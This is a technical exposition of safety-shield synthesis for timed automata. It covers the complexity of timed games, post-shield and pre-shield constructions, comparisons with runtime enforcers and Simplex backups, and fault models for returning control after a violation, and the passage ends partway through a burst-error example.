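Deciding who wins a timed safety game is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the running time of any algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the input. A count of regions shows where the growth comes from. A region is a smallest block of clock values that the constraints of the automaton can never tell apart, and for a set $X$ of clocks with largest constants $c_x$, each location has at most

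$$|X|!\cdot2^{|X|}\cdot\prod_{x\in X}(2c_x+2)$$

of them. For the corridor light, with constants 4 and 6, the bound is $2\cdot4\cdot10\cdot14=1{,}120$. Measuring the same times in thousandths of a unit raises the constants to 4,000 and 6,000 and the bound to about 768 million.

Zones largely avoid this growth. In the finer unit, two inequalities still describe the winning region of Lit, $y\le6{,}000$ and $y-x\le2{,}000$. But zones can overlap, so an algorithm may process the same region many times, and Cassez and colleagues concede that their zone-based algorithm is not optimal in theory. An algorithm that worked directly on regions would take time proportional to the size of the region graph, but that graph is usually far too large to build.

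Asarin, Maler and Pnueli point out in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Timed Systems* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, and that describing sets of states by formulas does not prevent this growth in the worst case. Ten corridor lights under one common rule have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations of locations, not counting the error location, and 20 clocks. If the lights' rules are independent, ten small shields are much better than one large one.

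Cassez and colleagues measured the growth on a model of a factory cell, in which a two-armed robot carries metal plates from a belt to a press and on to another belt. The controller decides what the robot does, but not how long it takes to turn, when plates arrive or how the press behaves. With 2 to 7 plates, the models had 4 to 10 clocks. On a computer with 3 GB of memory, the version with all the main optimisations took the following times:

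| Plates | A winning strategy exists | No winning strategy exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 5 | 2.0 s | 7.0 s |
| 6 | 12.0 s | 135.1 s |
| 7 | 124 s | 4,075 s |

The unoptimised version ran out of memory at five plates even when a strategy existed. Much of the improvement came from discarding a new zone if an earlier one already contained it. The hardware is two decades old, so the absolute times matter less than how they grow with each added plate. Adding the seventh plate multiplied the time by 10 in one column and by 30 in the other. Showing that no strategy exists also took much longer than finding one, which is a problem for designers because they may have to try several impossible specifications before they find a possible one.

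### When no shield exists

If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee the requirement. A small change to the corridor light can cause this. Suppose that every call while the light is on restarts the minimum of 4 units, so that the second visitor also gets enough light, while the deadline still runs from the first call. Calls come at times 0 and 3. If the light is switched on before the second call, it is still on at time 3 and then has to stay on until at least time 7, which is past the deadline. Switching it on only after the second call also misses the deadline.

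The designer can change the rule, the assumptions about the opponent or the powers of the shield:

- Weakening the rule works only if the change removes the conflict. A longer deadline is no use here, because a call every 3 units keeps $x$ below 4 for ever. Letting the minimum run only from the moment the light comes on does work, and brings back the original requirement.
- An assumption that calls come more than 6 units apart also restores the original winning region. A gap of more than 4 units would be enough for a shield to exist, but it would have to switch the light on the instant a call arrives.
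- An extra output that disables the button while the light is on takes the harmful move away from the opponent. This needs a button that the shield can disable, so it changes the machine as well as the model.

An assumption takes the least effort to write down but is the easiest to get wrong, since a visitor may press the button after 3 time units even if the assumption rules that out.

To choose among these changes, the designer needs to know why the shield is impossible. Solving the game with the players swapped gives the opponent's winning strategy, but for a realistic specification that strategy can be too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest way the environment can force a violation. Their specifications count time in steps and can refer to numbers, but are not timed automata.

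In one example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ and the shield chooses a whole number $y$. If $x<2$, then $y$ must be greater than 1 at the next step. If $x\ge2$, then $y$ must be less than $x$ immediately. The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2, since no whole number is both greater than 1 and less than 2.

The method finds such sequences by using a solver to check whether the environment has $k$ moves that lead to a violation for every possible response, first for $k=1$, then for $k=2$, and so on. The sequence 1, 2 is an unconditional explanation because it leads to a violation whatever the shield does. The calls at times 0 and 3 in the corridor are another. If no fixed sequence works, a conditional explanation lets the environment choose each move based on the shield's earlier ones.

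Rodríguez and colleagues describe how the two kinds of explanation could help with a drone that has to avoid obstacles in the wind. One explanation shows gusts so strong that the drone hits an obstacle whatever it does. Another shows the wind suddenly reversing direction, which the specification allows but real wind would not do. The designer can then limit how strong the wind is in the model, or how fast it changes, until a shield exists. Limiting how fast it changes looks easier to defend, because strong gusts may be real.

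The tests used eight industrial specifications, each in one version with a violating strategy and one without. The search for unconditional explanations covered 100 steps in under 20 seconds. For conditional explanations, the faster of the two methods took about 6 to 90 minutes to cover only 10 steps. A specification with time limits of 0.2 and 20 seconds already needs 100 steps, which only the unconditional search could handle, but that search can miss a violation that depends on observing the shield's behavior.

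## Building the shield and attaching it to the controller

The winning region determines which actions are safe. A shield also needs a rule for when to intervene, and Bloem and colleagues write that rule into the timed game before they solve it. They give one algorithm for a post-shield and a shorter one for a pre-shield. Both take only the specification as input, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without computing a new shield.

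### The post-shield algorithm

A post-shield interrupts the connection between the controller and the machine. In the light-switch example, the controller's *on* and *off* go to the shield, and only the shield's own outputs reach the light. The algorithm marks the shield's outputs with a prime, *on′* and *off′*. It has five steps:

1. Copy the monitor. The original, mSpec, observes the controller's outputs. The copy, mSpec′, has its own clocks and reacts only to the primed outputs, so it tracks what the light actually does.
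2. Build a control component, Ctr. It produces the primed outputs, and it is the only part of the model whose actions the shield controls.
3. Run the three parts together as a timed game, $\mathcal{G}=\text{mSpec}\mid\text{mSpec}'\mid\text{Ctr}$. The controller's outputs belong to the opponent.
4. Solve the game for the query $\text{control}: A\Box\,\neg\,\text{mSpec}'.\text{ERR}$, which asks for a strategy that keeps mSpec′ out of its error location. The query leaves out the error location of mSpec, because the shield can't stop the controller from making mistakes.
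5. Restrict the game to the winning strategy. A primed output remains only in states where the strategy permits it, and time can pass only while the strategy permits waiting.

The result is again a timed automaton. *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems* (2012) states that this holds for any safety game under its most permissive strategy, and that an algorithm can build the automaton from the original game. At run time, the shield therefore only has to store a few locations and clock values and compare the clocks with fixed bounds.

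Ctr makes the shield defer to the controller. Without it, a program that ignored the controller and blinked the light by itself would also win the game. Ctr has three kinds of action:

- Before a fault, it can only copy the controller's outputs.
- After a fault, it can produce any output at any time.
- In a last-chance state, it can produce any output that mSpec′ allows, even if the controller has made no mistake.

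A fault here is an output that leaves the winning region, which can happen well before mSpec reaches ERR. Opening the water tank's valve at 95 litres is a fault, although the tank overflows only later, if at all. Engineers therefore have to find the winning region and the last-chance states of the specification on its own before they can write Ctr. In the corridor light, for example, the shield has to switch the light on 2 units after a call, but a monitor that checked only the rules would report nothing until 6 units after the call.

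### An early output and a missing one

For the light switch, this preliminary work is trivial. Every legal state is in the winning region, because the light can always still change in time. The last-chance states are Off with the clock at 3 and On with the clock at 5. After a fault, the winning strategy gives the shield the following options, where $x'$ is the clock of mSpec′:

| State of mSpec′ | Options |
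| --- | --- |
| Off, $x'<3$ | *on′* or wait |
| Off, $x'=3$ | *on′* |
| On, $x'<1$ | wait |
| On, $1\le x'<5$ | *off′* or wait |
| On, $x'=5$ | *off′* |

Suppose the controller switches the light on at time 2 and outputs *off* at time 2.5, when the light has been on for only 0.5 units:

| Time | Controller | mSpec | Shield | mSpec′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | *on* | On, $x=0$ | *on′* | On, $x'=0$ |
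| 2.5 | *off* | ERR | nothing | On, $x'=0.5$ |
| 3 | nothing | ERR | *off′* | Off, $x'=0$ |

The early *off* takes mSpec to ERR and sets a variable that records the fault. Ctr stops copying, so the light stays on. At time 3 the light has been on for the required minimum of 1 unit, and the shield switches it off. The strategy would also allow switching off at any later time up to 7, so the programmer has to add the rule that the shield switches off as early as possible.

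Suppose the controller switches the light on at time 2 and then does nothing. Until time 7, the shield has no output to copy and may not produce one of its own. At time 7 both clocks reach 5, and the strategy no longer permits waiting. An *on′* would be an error because the light is already on, so the shield outputs *off′*.

At that instant mSpec is still in On, since it has received no *off* from the controller, and it moves to ERR as soon as any time passes. This move must also count as a fault, although Bloem and colleagues describe the fault variable as set by a wrong output and here the controller has produced no output. If Ctr stayed in copying mode, its only possible response to a late *off* at time 7.2 would be to send *off′* to a light that is already off, which is an error.

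### Correctness

A post-shield Sh is correct if

$$(\text{Sys}\mid\text{Sh})\le\text{Spec}$$

holds for every controller Sys, including one that produces outputs at random or none at all. The proof in the preprint is essentially one step. The strategy removes every transition that leaves the winning region, so the shield's outputs satisfy the specification.

That conclusion is right, but removing transitions isn't enough on its own. If the removal left the shield without any output at a deadline, the model would simply stop, while the real light would stay on. The proof also needs to show that a safe move always remains. This follows from checking that mSpec′ never leaves the winning region:

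- If the controller's output is correct, the shield copies it, and both monitors move to the same state inside the region.
- If the output is wrong, the shield does not copy it, so mSpec′ stays where it was.
- Waiting can take mSpec′ out of the region only through a last-chance state. There the shield has a safe output, since otherwise the state would be losing, and Ctr lets the shield use it.
- An input from outside cannot lead out of the region, because the definition of the region already allows for everything the opponent can do.

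The case of waiting depends on closed deadlines. With the invariant $x<5$, On has no last-chance state. If the controller issues no action, Ctr is never allowed to act, and both monitors reach ERR at $x=5$. The solver reports that no strategy exists, although switching off at $x=4$ would have been safe. The theorem still holds for every shield the algorithm produces, but the algorithm produces none for some requirements that a shield could enforce. Replacing $x<5$ with $x\le4.9$ avoids the problem, provided the unit of time is chosen so that the bound is a whole number.

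### No unnecessary deviation

The other property is that the shield must not interfere with the controller needlessly. An output is correct if it leads to a state in the winning region. If every output on a trace of the controller is correct and no state on the trace is a last-chance state, the shielded system must produce exactly the same outputs.

According to the proof, Ctr cannot alter an action before a fault occurs. To keep a trace intact, the shield must also copy each output without delay. If the controller outputs *on* at time 2 and the shield sends *on′* at time 2.3, the action is unchanged but the light comes on late. The copying step must therefore be urgent, meaning that no time passes in the model between an output and its copy.

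The property claimed in the proof is also stronger than the one in the definition. At a last-chance state the shield may act although no fault has occurred. For example, a controller that always keeps the light on for exactly 5 units never breaks the rules, but at $x=5$ the shield may switch the light off before the controller does. No post-shield could avoid this, because it can't detect at $x=5$ whether the controller is about to act, and waiting longer would break the deadline.

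In this example the interference is harmless. If the controller's *off* arrives at the same instant as the shield's *off′*, both monitors end up in Off with their clocks at 0, and the program only has to avoid sending a second *off′*. The interference can cause problems when more than one output is legal at the deadline. If the light also had a dim setting, the shield might send *off′* just as the controller sends *dim*. The monitors would then be in different states without a recorded fault, so the model has to treat this case as a fault too.

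Taken literally, the definition excludes any trace that contains a last-chance state, so it also gives no guarantee for the rest of the run after such a state. A controller that acts at arbitrary moments will hardly ever reach one, because it would have to hit $x=5$ exactly, but a controller that acts only at whole time units can do so often, since the bounds in the specification are also whole numbers.

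### After the first fault

After a fault, the two properties require only that the shield's outputs be legal. In the example with the early *off*, mSpec stays in ERR from time 2.5 onwards, so no part of the model follows the controller any more. The shield could keep blinking the light by itself for ever, even if the controller made only that one mistake.

A programmer can lessen this by letting the shield copy the controller whenever the controller's output is legal. If the controller outputs *on* at time 5, the light has been off for 2 time units, and the shield can forward the output. But the controller's clock may have restarted at time 2.5, when it sent *off*, while the light's clock restarted at time 3. The basic construction doesn't ensure that the two clocks ever agree again, so guaranteeing the return of control requires additional models of what the fault did to the controller.

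The algorithm also doesn't rank the legal replacements, whereas shields for digital circuits usually do. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such shields as correcting an output within the same clock cycle and choosing the replacement that differs from the original in the fewest bits. The paper extends the method to real-valued signals, for which a legal replacement may still be unsuitable. In its engine example, the relative error of the air-fuel ratio must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 in one operating mode. When the controller exceeds the limit, a solver may return −0.19, 0 or any other value in the range, but a sudden jump to any of these may be unacceptable in an engine that needs a steady signal. The paper therefore adds a preference for smooth corrections.

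A timed shield needs a similar preference, covering the timing of outputs as well as their values. If an output comes too early, sending it at the earliest legal moment seems the natural choice. If the controller misses a deadline and several outputs are legal, the specification alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### The pre-shield algorithm

A pre-shield never has to correct an output, because it tells the controller in advance which ones are safe. This makes the algorithm shorter:

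1. Build a Ctr with a single location and, for every output, a loop without a guard. It can produce any output at any time.
2. Form the game $\mathcal{G}=\text{mSpec}\mid\text{Ctr}$. One monitor is enough, because the machine receives exactly what the controller sends.
3. Solve the game for the query $\text{control}: A\Box\,\neg\,\text{mSpec}.\text{ERR}$.
4. During operation, keep track of the current state and send the controller a list of the actions that are safe in it.

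For the light switch, the pre-shield's lists contain the options from the post-shield's table, without the primes. The pre-shield offers these options to the controller from the start, while the post-shield chooses from them itself after a fault.

A pre-shield is correct if its list never contains a wrong action, and it is not unnecessarily restrictive if its list contains every correct action. A pre-shield with both properties must list exactly the correct actions, so any two such pre-shields for the same specification send the same lists. Two post-shields, however, may replace the same bad output differently.

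The definitions refer only to "actions", so "wait" has to count as an action for them to be useful. Otherwise a list that always included "wait" would satisfy both definitions and let the light stay on for ever.

The correctness proof is again that solving the game removes every transition out of the winning region. For the other property, Bloem and colleagues argue that Ctr starts with every output available and that the solution keeps all the correct ones. This holds only if the solver returns the most permissive strategy, and many definitions of a strategy are too restrictive for that. In *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), for example, a strategy picks a single option after each run, either one action or waiting. Such a strategy could operate the light, but a pre-shield based on it would list only one option at a time, leaving the agent no choice.

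### How the list changes while time passes

The controller's options can change even if nothing happens except that time passes. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with two clocks and two outputs, *a* and *b*:

$$a:\ 1<x<5,\ 2<y<5\qquad\qquad b:\ 4<x<8,\ 3<y<6$$

Each output is available inside a rectangle of clock values. As time passes, the state moves diagonally through the plane, because both clocks grow at the same rate, and it may cross both rectangles. If both clocks start at 1, the available outputs change as follows:

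| Time waited, $d$ | Clock values | Available outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0\le d\le1$ | 1 to 2 | none |
| $1<d\le3$ | above 2, up to 4 | *a* |
| $3<d<4$ | between 4 and 5 | *a* and *b* |
| $4\le d<5$ | 5 to just below 6 | *b* |
| $d\ge5$ | 6 and above | none |

Whether the two outputs overlap depends on the starting values of $x$ and $y$. If $x$ starts at 0 and $y$ at 1, *a* becomes unavailable after exactly 4 time units and *b* becomes available only after that, so they never overlap.

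In each row, the shield adds "wait" to the list as long as the state can stay in its current zone. In the top row, "wait" is the only item, so the controller still has an allowed option even though it has no output to choose. When a zone ends, the shield sends the next list if any later zone offers an output. Otherwise, it sends the current list again without "wait", and the controller must immediately produce one of the outputs on it. The shield also recalculates everything whenever an input or output occurs.

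Here, the list should shrink to *b* alone just before $d=5$, but the bound $y<6$ is open, so there is no last legal moment to shrink it. A practical shield would have to use a closed bound such as $y\le5.9$ and remove "wait" when $y$ reaches 5.9.

The rule for removing "wait" is also too strict for optional outputs. Suppose a chime may sound within 5 units after a door opens but does not have to. The zone in which the chime is legal ends at 5 units, and no later zone allows an output, so the rule would force the optional chime to sound. A programmer can avoid this by taking "wait" directly from the winning strategy, which includes it in every state where waiting is safe.

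### Choosing a position

The two designs ask different things of the controller:

| | Post-shield | Pre-shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the controller must do | nothing beyond its normal work | choose from the list, and act at once when "wait" is missing |
| Who makes the final choice | the controller until a fault or a last-chance state, then the shield | always the controller |
| Effect of an unsafe choice | the shield withholds or replaces it | the guarantee no longer holds |
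| Monitors in the game | two | one |

Bloem and colleagues define the pre-shield's guarantee for any controller, but also state that the controller must pick its outputs from the list. A programming error that made the controller ignore the list would remove the protection. Engineers who don't trust the controller to follow the list could use both shields. As long as the controller obeyed the lists, the post-shield would have nothing to correct and could act by itself only at last-chance states.

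The extra monitor makes the post-shield's game larger. For the light switch, it adds a second clock, which raises the usual upper bound on the number of regions for each combination of locations from $2\cdot12=24$ to $2\cdot4\cdot12\cdot12=1{,}152$. Most of these regions never occur, since the two clocks agree until the first fault. But if a specification is already near the solver's limit, the increase could determine which kind of shield can be built.

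Bloem and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a pre-shield for reinforcement learning. First, the agent makes every choice itself, so it can pick the safe action it expects to bring the most reward, whereas a post-shield computed from the specification does not take rewards into account. Second, in earlier results they cite, removing unsafe options made learning much faster.

Lists of actions cause a problem in timed models that they don't cause in step-by-step models, because many agents make decisions only at fixed intervals. Suppose an agent decides every 2 time units, and the light has been on for 4. "Wait" is still on the list, but the agent's next decision comes at 6 units, after the deadline. The shield must either prompt the agent at 5 units or remove "wait" at 4. A shield computed from a model that includes the decision interval would remove "wait" at the right time automatically.

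With a post-shield, the learning program needs a rule for assigning rewards after a correction. In the timed case, the rule must also cover corrections the shield makes while the agent is waiting. For example, if the shield switches off a light that the agent has left on, there is no rejected output to penalise, so any penalty has to go to the agent's decision to wait.

### Enforcers that delay events

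A post-shield that receives *off* at time 2.5 and sends *off′* at time 3 may look like the buffers that delay outputs in earlier work on enforcing timed requirements. In *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, Renard, Falcone and colleagues divide events into controllable ones, which the enforcer can store and release later, and uncontrollable ones, which it must pass on immediately. The enforcer can hold a stored event forever, but it can't delete one or change the order of the controllable events.

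One of their examples is a shared storage device. A user must log in before writing, nobody may write while the device is locked, and a write must come at least 2 time units after the last unlock signal. Suppose the enforcer can delay only writes and the user has logged in. An unlock signal arrives at time 4 and a write at time 5, so the enforcer stores the write and schedules its release for time 6. If somebody locks the device at time 5.5, the enforcer must hold the write longer. If the next unlock signal arrives at time 9, the enforcer can release the write at time 11.

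Other enforcers can also discard events. *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* describes an enforcer that delays an event if this can make it legal and otherwise suppresses it, which can let the system run for longer. Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron (2023) consider enforcers with finite memory, as all real ones have. Limited memory is not a problem for a timed shield, because it stores the state of its monitors rather than a queue of events.

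The difference is greater when the controller sends nothing. An enforcer that only delays or discards events can't release one it never received. If the light has been on for 5 units without an event from the controller, the enforcer's buffer is empty and the light stays on, whereas a shield can produce the missing *off′* itself.

Renard and colleagues also use a weaker notion of correctness for timed requirements, in which the output may violate the requirement for a while, provided it eventually satisfies it. They chose this notion because it lets the enforcer handle more requirements and release more events. The weaker notion suits requirements that a later event can still fulfil, but not safety requirements, because no later event can undo a violation of those.

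Bloem and colleagues make a different distinction, writing that earlier timed enforcement dealt only with static programs, while shields work with reactive systems, which respond continually to their surroundings. This seems unfair to Renard and colleagues, whose enforcer has to prepare for every possible sequence of uncontrollable events. They determine when it can safely wait by computing the largest set of states from which no such sequence can prevent a later correction. The calculation is very similar to finding a winning region, and it can also show that enforcement is impossible. For example, if *a* is legal only from time 2 onwards and the enforcer can't delay it, the enforcer can't correct an *a* that occurs at time 1.

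### Backup controllers

Another established approach, the Simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the system switches between a high-performance part and a high-assurance part, so that it has the features of the first and the safety of the second. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

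The basic post-shield is close to this design. It follows the controller until a fault or a deadline and then uses a strategy known to be safe. According to Bloem and colleagues, the difference is that their algorithm computes both the backup behaviour and the switching rule from the specification.

This affects how soon the system has to switch. Suppose a backup controller for the corridor light switches the light on as soon as it takes over and off again 5 units later. To meet the deadline of 6 units after the call, it must take over no later than 1 unit after the call. The computed shield can wait until 2 units, because its strategy includes keeping the light on for the minimum of 4. In general, a system with a fixed backup must switch while that backup can still keep it safe, whereas the shield's winning region includes every state from which some safe behaviour exists in the model.

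A hand-built backup can do more than obey the safety rules. For example, it can bring an aircraft back to steady flight, while a basic shield treats all behaviour that obeys those rules as equally good. Designers can also base the backup on the physics of the machine, including speeds and distances that the clocks of a timed automaton can't represent.

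## Guaranteeing that control returns after a violation

The basic post-shield may keep overriding a controller that made one mistake and has behaved correctly ever since. This wastes whatever the controller does well beyond meeting the requirement, such as saving energy. In the 2020 preprint, Bloem and colleagues therefore extend the post-shield so that it returns control, provided the fault is of a kind the designers listed in advance.

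Returning control is difficult because the shield observes the controller's outputs but not its internal location and clocks. The specification is deterministic, so the shield can infer these from the outputs until the controller makes a mistake, but not afterwards. Suppose the light goes off at time 0 and has to come on by time 3. At time 2 the controller sends a second *off*, which is illegal, so the shield blocks it. If the controller also restarted its clock at time 2, it may not send the next *on* until time 5. A shield that simply went back to copying the controller's outputs could then miss the deadline, even though the controller makes no second mistake by its own clock.

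Bloem and colleagues encountered such a mismatch in 2015, when they tested a shield on a bus arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared connection. Once the arbiter starts a burst of four transfers, it may not start another access until a "ready" signal has been on in four time steps. They planted a bug that made the arbiter count the first step of a burst even if the signal was off. The arbiter then tried to start a new burst at step 7, one step too early, and the shield suppressed the start. The arbiter's counter kept running as if the burst had begun, so the arbiter could not start another before step 11. The mismatch did no harm because the rule never requires the arbiter to start a burst, but under a requirement with deadlines, failing to act can also be a violation.

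### Hypotheses about the fault

Bloem and colleagues assume that every violation comes from a transient fault, which happens once, with correct behaviour before and after it. The shield can't observe what the fault did inside the controller, so it uses several hypotheses, called fault models. Each fault model consists of two copies of the specification, one for before the fault and one for after, joined by a single edge that represents the fault. In the preprint's example, that edge is an *off* in location Off that wrongly resets the clock and leaves the location unchanged.

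The preprint lists five types of fault. The corridor light, with clock $x$ for the time since the light came on and clock $y$ for the time since the call, can illustrate all of them:

| Fault | What happens in the controller | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any location | It continues from an arbitrary location | After a wrong output in Lit, it continues from Idle, Called or Lit |
| Next location | It produces a wrong output but continues from a valid successor location | It sends *off* after 2 units instead of 4 and continues from Idle |
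| Wrong reset | It sets a clock to 0 when it should not | It resets $y$ in Lit, which pushes back its deadline for *off* |
| Swapped clocks | It exchanges the values of clocks | $x=1$, $y=3$ becomes $x=3$, $y=1$, so *off* can come after 1 more unit instead of 3 |
| Missing reset | It leaves out a reset, so a clock is too high | *on* does not reset $x$, so *off* can come too early |

To cover the first row, the designer needs a fault model for every location in the specification. The next-location type needs models only for the valid successors. A fault can also affect the location and the clocks together.

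All the fault models run in parallel and follow the controller's outputs. The shield discards a model if the controller produces an output that the model does not allow or waits longer than it permits. The correct model remains, but others may remain with it, and the shield cannot identify the correct one. It therefore returns control only when all the remaining models and mSpec′, the monitor of what the light actually does, are in the same location with the same clock values, so that it no longer matters which model is correct.

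### The two guarantees

Both definitions consider a controller that satisfies one of the fault models. The controller's single fault takes mSpec, which monitors the controller's outputs, to its error location at time $t_1$.

Guaranteed recovery requires a time $t_2>t_1$, however late, after which the shield passes on every output unchanged. The time-bounded version requires the shield to do this from $t_1+T$ onwards.

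The algorithm keeps the parts of the basic post-shield and adds a monitor for each of the $n$ fault models. The timed game becomes

$$\mathcal{G}=\text{mSpec}^{f_1}\mid\dots\mid\text{mSpec}^{f_n}\mid\text{mSpec}\mid\text{mSpec}'\mid\text{Ctr}.$$

Let Agree stand for the condition that every fault model is either out of the running or in the same state as mSpec′:

$$\text{Agree}=\forall i.\,\bigl[\text{mSpec}^{f_i}.\text{ERR}\ \vee\ (\text{mSpec}^{f_i}.\ell=\text{mSpec}'.\ell\ \wedge\ \text{mSpec}^{f_i}.x=\text{mSpec}'.x)\bigr].$$

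With several clocks, the last equation has to hold for each of them. The two queries are then

$$\text{control}: A\Box\,\neg\,\text{mSpec}'.\text{ERR}\ \wedge\ (\text{mSpec}.\text{ERR}\ \text{leadsto}\ \text{Agree}),$$

$$\text{control}: A\Box\,\neg\,\text{mSpec}'.\text{ERR}\ \wedge\ (\text{mSpec}.\text{ERR}\ \text{leadsto}_{\le T}\ \text{Agree}).$$

Under the first query, the light must never violate the requirement, and Agree must eventually hold after every violation by the controller. The second query adds that this must happen within $T$ time units. As in the basic construction, the shield is the game restricted to the winning strategy, but the strategy now also removes legal moves that would prevent recovery.

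Bloem and colleagues prove the guarantee in one sentence, by referring to the query, but an implementation needs a little more. After a fault, the variable that records it stays set, and while it is set, Ctr may produce any output. Reaching Agree does not clear the variable, so the program has to clear it and restart mSpec and the fault models from the shared state. Agree is also true if every fault model is in its error location. In that case the shield has no information about the controller's state, and the program should treat this as a failed assumption, not as a recovery.

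The bound $T$ also starts only when mSpec reaches its error location, which can be after the shield takes over. If the corridor light's controller sends *on* 3 units after a call, a violation is already unavoidable and the shield takes over at once. But mSpec does not reach its error location until 6 units after the call, so the controller may be without control for $T+3$ units.

### A recovery time for the light switch

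Take the controller that switches the light on at time 2 and sends *off* too early, at time 2.5. Suppose the designer lists two hypotheses, both of which put the controller in Off. Under the reset hypothesis, its clock went back to 0 at time 2.5. Under the missing-reset hypothesis, the clock ran on from 0.5. If the next *on* comes at time 4.5, the recovery goes like this:

| Time | Event | Reset hypothesis | Missing-reset hypothesis | mSpec′ |
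| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | *off*, which the shield blocks | Off, 0 | Off, 0.5 | On, 0.5 |
| 3 | *off′* from the shield | Off, 0.5 | Off, 1 | Off, 0 |
| 4.5 | *on*, which the shield copies | On, 0 | On, 0 | On, 0 |

The *on* is legal under both hypotheses and resets the clock in both. The shield copies it, which also resets the clock of mSpec′, and control returns 2 time units after the fault.

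The bound follows from the rule that the light may stay off for at most 3 units. Under the reset hypothesis the next *on* must come by time 5.5, and under the missing-reset hypothesis by time 5. So $T=3$, counted from the fault at 2.5. A smaller bound would fail because the controller may legally wait that long, and until then the shield has no output that would make the clocks equal. If time 5 passes without an *on*, the shield can discard the missing-reset hypothesis, but the recovery isn't over, because the remaining hypothesis puts the controller's clock at 2.5 while the light's clock is at 2.

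However, this calculation assumes that the light is already off when the *on* arrives. The specification sets no minimum time in Off, so the controller may send its next *on* at time 2.8. The light has then been on for only 0.8 units and may not go off before time 3, so the shield cannot copy the *on*. Both hypotheses now put the controller in On with its clock at 0, while mSpec′ is in On with its clock at 0.8. The shield's next chance to bring them into agreement is the controller's *off*, which it can copy if it comes by time 7. But the controller may wait until 7.8, and the light must go off by 7.

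In the worst case, the clocks never agree again. They can become equal only if the controller and the shield reset them at the same instant and end up in the same location. In On, the shield's 5-unit limit expires 0.8 units before the controller's, so the shield has to switch the light off while the controller can still wait and send its *off* just afterwards. Switching earlier doesn't help, because the controller can respond as soon as its own 1-unit minimum is over. When the controller sends *off*, the light is either off or has been back on for less than 1 unit. Either way, the controller can time its next *on* so that the light has again been on for less than 1 unit, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes at least 1 unit and breaks no rule, so no strategy wins either recovery game for this specification and this fault.

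A real controller is unlikely to behave like this, but the game has to allow for it. If the designer knows that the controller always waits at least 1 time unit after sending *off*, they can add this assumption to the fault models. The earliest possible *on* is then at time 3.5, the shield can have the light off by time 3, and $T=3$ holds for every early *off*. The shield loses some freedom, because the basic strategy let it leave the light on until time 7 and now it has to switch the light off before the controller's next *on* can arrive.

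The same assumption helps with the repeated *off* at time 2, after which the light has to come on by time 3 but the controller may wait until 5. The shield can switch the light on at time 2 and off again at time 3, which restarts the 3-unit limit. It can then wait for the controller's *on*. The recovery adds a blink that the controller did not command and that is not part of the requirement.

### Where the guarantee fails

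No shield can guarantee recovery from a fault that alters a clock the controller never resets. For example, a requirement might use a clock that measures the total time since installation. If a fault changes the controller's copy of that clock from 40 to 50, the copy stays 10 ahead of the actual clock forever.

A second fault during the recovery may leave the controller in a state that none of the fault models describes. The shield might then discard all the models, or return control when the remaining ones agree on the wrong state. It therefore no longer guarantees that control returns correctly, but the light still obeys the requirement because mSpec′ tracks the shield's own outputs and does not depend on the fault models.

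A single fault outside the list has the same effect. The five types do not include a clock that jumps to an arbitrary value or runs too slowly. Even a missing reset can be hard to model if it accompanies a legal output. The same *on* then may or may not reset the clock, and no violation distinguishes the two cases. A model that allows both is nondeterministic, but the construction requires deterministic automata.

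A longer list makes the game larger. According to Bloem and colleagues, covering every fault in a category can take exponentially many fault models, and the state space and the synthesis time grow accordingly. For example, combining every location with every set of wrongly reset clocks takes

$$|L|\cdot2^{|X|}$$

models. That is 12 for the corridor light. Each model has its own copies of both clocks, so the game gains 24 clocks on top of the 4 in the two ordinary monitors. The factory-cell games of Cassez and colleagues had at most 10 clocks, and the hardest took more than an hour. For ten corridor lights under one common rule, the formula gives about 62 billion models.

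Designers therefore have to choose a few likely faults, and the guarantee covers only those. The preprint gives no evidence of how well this works in practice. Its platoon experiments use post-shields without the recovery guarantee, so they provide no recovery times.

### Recovery bounds counted in steps

The same problem arises with shields for digital circuits, but these have no clocks to track. The $k$-stabilizing shields that Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015 can therefore store every state that the controller might be in. After a violation, the stored set contains every state to which a legal output would have led, which corresponds to the next-location fault. In a variant, it contains all states, as in the any-location fault. A shield cannot in general track every possibility when clocks are real-valued, so timed shields need a list of fault models.

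The bound $k$ limits how many consecutive outputs the shield may change, starting with the step in which a violation becomes unavoidable. In the traffic-light example, the controller once switched from green on the farm road straight to green on the highway, skipping the red phase. The shield replaced this output with red for both roads. In the next step the controller showed green on the highway again, which was now legal, so the shield passed it on and $k=1$ was enough. The shield could instead have kept the farm road green for another step, but it would then have had to correct the next output as well.

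The synthesis tool tries $k=1$ and raises $k$ until it finds a shield. Bloem and colleagues show in an appendix that no finite $k$ works for some requirements. Suppose a circuit must choose one of two outputs and produce it forever. If it starts with an illegal third output, the shield has to replace that with one of the two and is then bound by that choice. If the circuit then produces the other one forever, the shield has to override it permanently after a single mistake. The appendix also describes a game that determines whether any finite $k$ exists, in which the shield must end the recovery phase infinitely often.

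Storing sets of states makes synthesis slow, and the upper bound on synthesis time grows exponentially with the number of states in the requirement. For combinations of the bus arbiter's rules, the tool took 0.1 seconds on one with 12 states and 242 seconds on one with 18. Three others, with 12, 17 and 23 states, exceeded the one-hour limit.

A $k$-stabilizing shield also relies on violations being rare, because a second one during the recovery puts it into its fail-safe mode. In 2016, Wu, Zeng and Wang, in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, removed this mode. Their example has two output signals that must not both be 1 while an input is 0. The controller breaks this rule twice in a row, at steps 3 and 4:

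| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
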